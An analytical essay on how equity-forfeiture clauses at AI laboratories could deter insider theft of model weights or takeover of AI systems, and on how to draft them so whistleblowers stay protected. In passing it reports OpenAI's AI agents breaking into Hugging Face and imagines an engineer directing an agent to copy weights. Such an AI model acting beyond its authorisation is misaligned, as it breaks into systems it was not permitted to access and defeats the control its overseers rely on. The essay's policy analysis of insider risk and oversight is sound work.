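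In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He began taking secrets about the computing systems Google uses to train AI models in 2022, and Google found out at the end of 2023. Prosecutors said that a Chinese start-up had offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares, and that he later founded his own company.

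In their main public statements, prosecutors did not give a value for the Google stock he would forfeit. Google is publicly traded, so he could sell his shares as soon as they vested, and they presumably kept vesting during the year and a half when nobody noticed the theft. The salary was ordinary for the field, which suggests he hoped to make his money from a stake in a new company. If so, the stock he would forfeit could deter him only if it was worth more to him than his hopeful estimate of that stake.

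All three men were leaving for another company. Unvested equity does not deter departing employees from stealing, just as it did not deter Jacob Coxon from speaking critically when he left. Ding's unvested Google stock might have persuaded him to stay, but once he had decided to leave, he would lose it whether or not he stole. Only money that the men would have kept if they left honestly, but lost if they stole, could have deterred them.

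### What a hostage can still do

The tool could be useful even if it wouldn't stop someone like Anthony Levandowski. If many thieves are employees about to leave, anything that persuades staff to stay will prevent some thefts that nobody has yet considered. It will also prevent some legal losses, since an engineer who moves to a rival takes what she remembers with her.

A hostage might also help to screen recruits if the company offers a choice. For example, it could offer $1 million now, or $1.3 million two years after the recruit leaves, which it must pay unless it proves that she misused her access. An honest recruit who can afford to wait has reason to prefer the larger sum. A recruit who intends to steal, and expects a 30% chance of losing the money, values the later payment at only $910,000 and would prefer the $1 million now.

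But it costs a thief only $90,000 to imitate an honest recruit. Someone who expects $20 million for the files would pay that, so the choice can screen out only thieves who expect small gains. Many honest people would also take the cash, because they have debts or don't trust the company to pay. A manager who suspected everyone who took the cash would be wrong about nearly all of them.

The clause looks most effective against small breaches, and preventing them also makes serious theft easier to detect. If careless copying and borrowed logins set off 200 alarms a week and the security team can investigate only 20, a real theft that sets off one alarm has a 10% chance of being investigated. If modest penalties for carelessness cut the number of alarms to 40, the chance rises to 50%. For a thief who stands to gain $20 million and would keep it even if caught, the hostage needed to deter him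 then falls from $200 million to $40 million, on the generous assumption that an investigation always leads to a penalty. That is still more than most employees have at stake, but the modest penalties do more to deter theft than any realistic increase in the hostage would.

### When the leader is the insider

The person best placed to seize control of a powerful AI system may be the chief executive, who may also decide whose shares to cancel. This differs from the case assumed so far, in which the company holds the hostage and the danger comes from a subordinate.

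The clause does little to restrain a rogue chief executive. He may have no equity to lose. Sam Altman, for example, told American senators in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. If the chief executive does hold equity, the people who would have to declare him in breach may report to him or owe him their board seats.

A rogue insider can also use the clause against the people who might stop him. An attempt to misuse a model at this scale would probably need help, or at least silence, from several engineers. If five of them know about it, and each has an even chance of reporting it independently of the others, the chance that nobody reports it is only 3%. If threatening their shares cuts each one's chance of reporting to 10%, the chance that nobody reports it rises to 59%. In practice, the engineers would influence each other, since one report might embolden the rest and seeing a colleague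 lose her shares might silence them.

A leader attempting a takeover could use the clause against employees without breaking the contract. If harm to the company's interests triggers the clause and the company decides what counts as harm, as in OpenAI's documents, he could treat a report to the board as harm. He could also apply milder pressure by approving one employee's share sale promptly and delaying another's. A clause meant to make a takeover riskier can therefore raise the leader's chance of success.

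### The staff letter of November 2023

A leader can benefit from employees' equity without threatening anyone. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. He was chief executive again within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

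At the time, OpenAI staff were waiting for a share sale led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, which would have valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many employees stood to lose a lot of money if the company fell apart, and bringing him back looked like the quickest way to prevent that. Nobody is known to have threatened anyone's equity that weekend. No threat was needed, because removing the chief executive already endangered the savings of the people the board needed to carry on the work.

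The sale can't explain why the newest employees signed. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size that year and its equity had a one-year cliff, so perhaps half of the staff had no vested units to sell. Even if all of the 70 or so people who didn't sign were among these newcomers, more than 80% of the newcomers would still have signed. But their unvested units would be worthless if the company collapsed, so equity may still have influenced them.

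Employees may have had other reasons to sign. The board said very little about why it had fired Altman, and many employees were angry at being asked to take the decision on trust. Many also liked working for him. Signing carried little risk because Microsoft had offered them jobs and said it would match their pay. Some staff later told Business Insider they had felt pressure from colleagues to sign.

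Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had serious doubts about Sam Altman but still wanted him to stay, because she feared that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She testified in 2026 that he had been deceptive at times and had created chaos, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. A person could fear the company's collapse without holding equity, although equity would make that fear stronger.

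The letter isn't evidence that Altman was a rogue insider, and a law firm's review for OpenAI's next board concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal. But a board that had caught a leader doing something dangerous would face the same staff with the same savings at stake. It might be unable to publish its evidence, and employees would have to decide within days whether to believe the board, while their equity gave them a reason to hope it was wrong.

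### Thefts that never happened

We would hear about cases like those of Serageldin, Levandowski and Ding even if hostages usually worked, so they don't show that hostages usually fail. An engineer who considers selling a method but decides against it because of her shares leaves no record, and neither does a thief whom nobody catches. The known cases involve only people who were not deterred and were caught, so however closely we study them, we can't learn how many others were deterred or escaped detection.

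Comparing companies wouldn't help much, because serious thefts are too rare. Suppose two companies have 5,000 employees each, and only one has a strong clause. Suppose also that one employee in 2,000 would steal each year without the clause, that the clause halves this rate, and that each company discovers 30% of its thefts. The company without the clause would discover about three thefts every four years, and the company with it would discover about three every eight years. Researchers would need roughly thirty years of records to have even a fair chance of detecting the difference.

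Small breaches are common enough to study, and vesting dates provide a natural test. A company could count careless downloads and other minor violations in the weeks before and after a large block of shares vests, or before and after a tender offer. If staff become noticeably more careless once their money is safe, the threat of losing it was restraining them. If nothing changes, the threat does little even where it should work best. The company would learn more from either result than from another famous theft, but it would learn little about whether the clause deters a thief who already has a buyer.

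## Drafting a clause that targets misuse of access and leaves speech free

OpenAI's old terms strongly deterred people from criticising the company but hardly deterred them from stealing from it. A company that wants the reverse has to decide which acts trigger a forfeiture, who judges whether someone committed one, who holds the money until then and who receives it afterwards. It also has to decide what speech to exempt and when employees first see the terms. California law probably protects vested shares from a clawback, so the examples here mostly use a deferred bonus as the hostage instead. The company promises the bonus at hiring and pays it two years after the employee leaves.

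### The trigger

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and called the official reason a pretext. He said OpenAI had told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Two of the three had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face that summer.

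"Mishandling sensitive information" could mean selling a training method to a competitor or emailing a worrying test result to a safety charity. If a company's definition of "cause" includes a phrase like that, its managers can treat the two alike. A clause aimed at rogue insiders needs to list specific acts, such as knowingly copying model weights out of the company's systems, selling secret methods, disabling a safeguard, or taking control of a model without authority. Sharing a test result should stay off the list, but copying weights belongs on it whoever receives them, since even a well-meaning charity may have weaker security than the laboratory.

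The best argument for a broad trigger is that nobody can foresee every harmful act. A list written in 2022 might not have covered an engineer who told an AI agent to do the copying for him. But when someone commits an act that the list leaves out, the company loses only the forfeiture. It can still dismiss or sue that person, and it can add the act to the list in later contracts.

If the company must prove theft to an arbitrator or a court, some thieves will keep their money. In the earlier example, where p was about 0.3, the company could prove 65% of the thefts it had traced. If a stricter standard cut that figure to 55%, p would drop to 0.25. But suppose the stricter standard also protected innocent employees, cutting their chance of losing their money from 10% to 1%. The deterrent depends on the gap between a thief's chance of losing the money and an innocent employee's. That gap would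 widen from 0.20 to 0.24, so each dollar at stake would deter slightly more.

Careless copying and borrowed logins need a separate schedule of small, fixed penalties. An employee who promptly reports her own mistake should lose nothing, or she will have a reason to hide it.

### Who decides and who holds the money

A company's security staff know its systems best and can act within hours, but they answer to managers who may want the accused person gone. Independent directors are less involved in the dispute, though they still get most of their evidence from managers and can lose their seats, as most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman did. An arbitrator chosen by both sides is more independent than either group, but slower and more expensive.

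The company can let a committee of independent directors freeze the bonus when it sees serious evidence of misuse, while allowing only an arbitrator or a court to cancel it. The freeze needs a time limit, because being able to freeze an employee's bonus indefinitely would give the company nearly as much power over her as being able to cancel it. The freeze might lapse after 90 days unless the arbitrator extends it. Arbitration is private, which protects secrets but can also hide a pattern of abuse, so the company should publish the number of freezes and forfeitures each year.

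In an escrow, an independent agent such as a bank holds an asset and follows written instructions about when to release it. Here the agent would pay the engineer two years after she left unless the arbitrator ordered otherwise. The company would have to bring a case to stop the payment, whereas if it held the money itself and refused to pay, she would have to sue. The company also benefits, because the money is still there if evidence appears late, as it did in Anthony Levandowski's case.

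Escrow is expensive. If 2,000 employees each have a $1 million bonus, the company must set aside $2 billion that it could have spent on computing power. Depositing shares instead would save cash, but the shares might lose their value. The escrow agent follows its instructions and doesn't judge whether a forfeiture is fair, so escrow offers little protection if the company has kept the power to decide who is guilty.

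### Where forfeited pay goes

A company that keeps what employees forfeit has a reason to find them guilty, the temptation Williamson warned about. To avoid this, the contract can require forfeited money to go to a charity. It should name in advance a charity that the company doesn't already support. Otherwise the company could reduce its own donation by the same amount. If the hostage is shares, the company has to transfer them to the charity rather than cancel them, because cancelling them would benefit the other owners.

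Sending forfeited equity to charity protects employees from a company that wants to keep the money, but not from managers who want to silence a critic. The threat works just as well on her because she loses the same amount either way.

### Exceptions for speech

A contract can protect more people than the law does. For example, California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff, and a company can give every employee and contractor the same protection by contract.

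Opinions are easy to protect because the clause can state that criticism, fair or unfair, never triggers a forfeiture. Limiting this protection to criticism about safety would only start arguments over what counts as safety.

Confidential facts are harder to write a clause for. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the bill before Congress, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose protecting public disclosure in three situations: when the employee has already reported the problem and nobody has acted within a reasonable time, when she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious, or when she reasonably believes that reporting would be futile or would lead to retaliation or concealed evidence. The protection would not cover classified information. A company could put these conditions in its contracts now, which would satisfy most of the last principle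 of the *Right to Warn* letter. It could also define a reasonable time, perhaps 30 days, or less if it is about to release the model.

The exception should cover only what someone reasonably needed for their report. Otherwise, a thief could copy 10,000 files, send one to a regulator and claim that the exception covers them all. The exception should never cover publishing model weights.

Staff who work with outside evaluators also need to know in advance what they may share. OpenAI, for example, let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the Hugging Face attack. If a company keeps an up-to-date list of approved organisations and topics, an employee can point to it when a manager later calls a conversation a leak.

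### When employees see the terms

The company should show a recruit the whole clause with her job offer and add no terms when she leaves. On her last day she needs only a page stating what the escrow agent holds for her and when it will pay, with nothing to sign.

Four years is a long time in AI, and a company may discover new dangers in that time. It can put new conditions in new awards. If it wants to change an old award, it can offer to pay for the change and let the employee refuse without losing anything. Some people will refuse, so staff doing the same job will have different terms, which is fair to them but makes more work for the company's lawyers.

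### What the company can put at stake

An employee who accepts these terms has to trust the company to keep its side of the deal, and the company can make that easier by posting a hostage of its own. For example, it could promise that if an arbitrator finds it punished an employee for protected speech, it will pay her twice what she lost and vest her remaining shares immediately.

Gitau and colleagues want similar terms in the federal bill. As drafted, it would give a successful whistleblower double back pay but doesn't mention equity. They argue that a payout of $600,000 would mean little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock for its staff. They also propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $400 million for a company with revenue of $40 billion. A contractual penalty would probably have to be much smaller, but the company could deposit it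 with the escrow agent so that a critic wouldn't have to pursue the company for the money.

Retaliation is hard to prove, so they would also copy a California rule that presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a report just to get this protection. The company would then have to produce records showing that its complaints about her work predate her report.

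At a private company, a guarantee about share sales may be worth more than a penalty. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. The company could promise that everyone with vested shares, including its critics, may sell in every tender offer on the same terms. If it left someone out, it would have to buy the same number of shares from that person at the same price. The company could still stop holding sales, but that would anger its current staff too.

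Shareholders would pay for these promises, while the manager who punished the critic might lose nothing. To correct this, executives could place some of their deferred pay in escrow and forfeit it if an arbitrator found they had ordered the retaliation.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

Governments can also give people a financial reason to blow the whistle. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names became known, 82% lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties changed significantly.

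Yet employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, and the False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf for fraud against it and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Three whistleblowers in the study received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Frivolous suits were no more common in healthcare than elsewhere, perhaps partly because whistleblowers who sue bear costs if they lose, which deters people with weak evidence.

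One study found that employees' share of the corporate frauds exposed by outsiders or staff fell from 18% to 13% after Congress strengthened job protection for whistleblowers in 2002. The study included fewer than thirty employee whistleblowers, so the drop could easily be due to chance, but the figures provide no evidence that job protection alone led more employees to expose fraud.

A Harvard study found no support for the common worry that whistleblower rewards encourage people to go straight to the authorities or make things up, according to Constantine Cannon's *Whistleblower Reward Programs Work, Harvard Business School Study Says*. Constantine Cannon is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in publicising that result.

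Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what motivates whistleblowers in general, using 30 cases drawn at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. At least 87% seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, while money played a part in only 27% of cases. The 27% figure may understate how much rewards could motivate people, because only four of the 30 used official procedures that could have paid them. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. The sample includes only well-known people who did speak out, so it can't show how many others would have come forward for money.

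One proposal is for an office for AI whistleblowers to pay them a share of any fine that results from their reports. The SEC pays 10% to 30%, and the proposal suggests a larger share for AI because employees may be giving up very lucrative careers. The reward must stay below the fine, or a company and an employee could stage a violation and split the profit. The office would also ban retaliation, accept anonymous reports, hire enough staff to read them, and advise people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation.

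This might offset only part of what the critic with $2 million at stake expected to lose. If the fine were $10 million, 10% to 30% of it would be $1 million to $3 million. If she thought her report had a one-in-five chance of leading to that fine, her expected reward would be $200,000 to $600,000, far less than her expected loss of $1.9 million. Her chances might be worse than that. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people, although many of those tips were presumably worthless.

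A reward of this kind also depends on a fine, and nobody can fine a company for a dangerous test that was legal. Donors could partly make up for this by promising to replace half of any equity a whistleblower loses, which would cut the critic's expected loss to $950,000. The donors would have to decide whose warnings deserved the money, and employees might reasonably wonder whether the donors would pay.

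### Two clauses compared

The table gives model wording for a bad clause and a revised one.

| | Bad clause | Revised clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any conduct that harms the Company's interests | Knowingly copying model weights out of Company systems, selling secret methods, disabling a safeguard, or taking control of a model without authority |
| Decision | The Company decides at its sole discretion | Independent directors may freeze the bonus for 90 days; only an arbitrator or court may extend the freeze or cancel the bonus, and cancelling it requires clear and convincing evidence |
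| Amount at stake | All shares, vested or unvested, and the proceeds of past sales | A $1 million bonus due two years after the employee leaves; vested shares are hers |
| Holder | The Company | An escrow agent, which pays on the due date unless an arbitrator or court orders otherwise |
| Recipient | The Company | A named charity with no ties to the Company |
| Speech | The employee must never disparage the Company | Criticism, reports to officials, and public warnings that meet the agreed conditions never trigger a forfeiture |
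| Changes | The Company may add conditions at any time, including on departure | No change to an existing bonus without the employee's written consent; nothing to sign on departure |
| Company's stake | None | Double compensation for retaliation; equal access to every share sale |

Suppose a critic, a thief and a falsely accused employee each have $3 million at the company. Under the bad clause, all of it is in shares the company can cancel. Under the revised clause, $2 million is in vested shares and $1 million is the bonus in escrow.

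The critic resigns and tells a newspaper that the company's tests are too weak. Under the bad clause, her expected loss is $2.85 million, because there is a 95% chance that the company will identify her and act. The revised clause takes nothing from her. If she also reveals an unpublished test result without first meeting the conditions, she still keeps the bonus, because that disclosure isn't on the list of triggers. But the company could sue her for breaking her NDA, and she would have to weigh that risk before speaking.

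The revised clause deters the thief less than the bad clause does. With the earlier figures, the bad clause deters him from thefts worth up to $600,000 to him (0.20 × $3 million), while the revised clause deters only those worth up to $240,000 (0.24 × $1 million). Neither would deter him if a buyer offered $20 million. For the revised clause to match the bad one, the company would need a $2.5 million bonus. However, these figures overstate how much the bad clause deters, because a court might not enforce it and the thief might spend or hide the proceeds of his shares before anyone caught him.

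A colleague copied secret files one night while using the third employee's login. Under the bad clause, a manager sees her account in the log, decides she is guilty and cancels $3 million in shares. She would have to sue to get them back. Under the revised clause, she keeps her $2 million in shares and can sell them in the next tender offer. The directors freeze her bonus, and the company has 90 days to persuade an arbitrator that the case is strong enough to continue. She may still lose her job, because the clause doesn't limit the company's power to dismiss her.

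### Problems that drafting can't solve

Delays hurt both the company and its critics. If a theft is discovered three years after the employee left, the agent has already paid him the bonus. Holding the bonus for five years would keep it from more thieves, but honest people would have to wait longer and would want more money in return. A critic may win her case a year after the company released the model she warned about.

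An arbitrator can examine evidence that the public can't see, but the facts may not settle the dispute. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal its investigation had confirmed the three researchers' misconduct, but that the company didn't identify the information or the organisation that received it. An arbitrator could require the company to disclose both. She might then find that an employee broke a rule about sharing documents, and that the company would have ignored the breach if he had been less outspoken. A contract can state which side wins in that situation, but the arbitrator still has to determine the managers' motives.

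Anonymous leaks are especially hard to handle if they mix a warning with secrets. Suppose a journalist receives a report in which three pages describe a failed safety test and ten explain how to defeat the safeguard. The company has good reason to look for the source, but its search will frighten people who would have leaked only the three pages. The source might qualify for an exception, but she can't claim it without giving her name.

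Better reporting channels would make such leaks less common. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests whistleblower programmes, with narrow, non-public reports, as one way to check that countries keep their promises about AI. AIWI runs a service that lets employees anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An employee could use it to find out whether her worry is justified before copying anything. Neither channel helps much if she has concluded that only publicity will make the company act.

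Leaders can also change the rules. A chief executive who controls the board can't easily touch bonuses already in escrow, but he can offer new hires worse terms, replace the directors who decide on freezes, or stop holding share sales. He might also pay existing staff to give up their protections. If he offered each $100,000, most might accept, since few people expect to become whistleblowers. If he had used an AI system to seize real power, he could ignore the arbitrator's orders unless a court could still enforce them.
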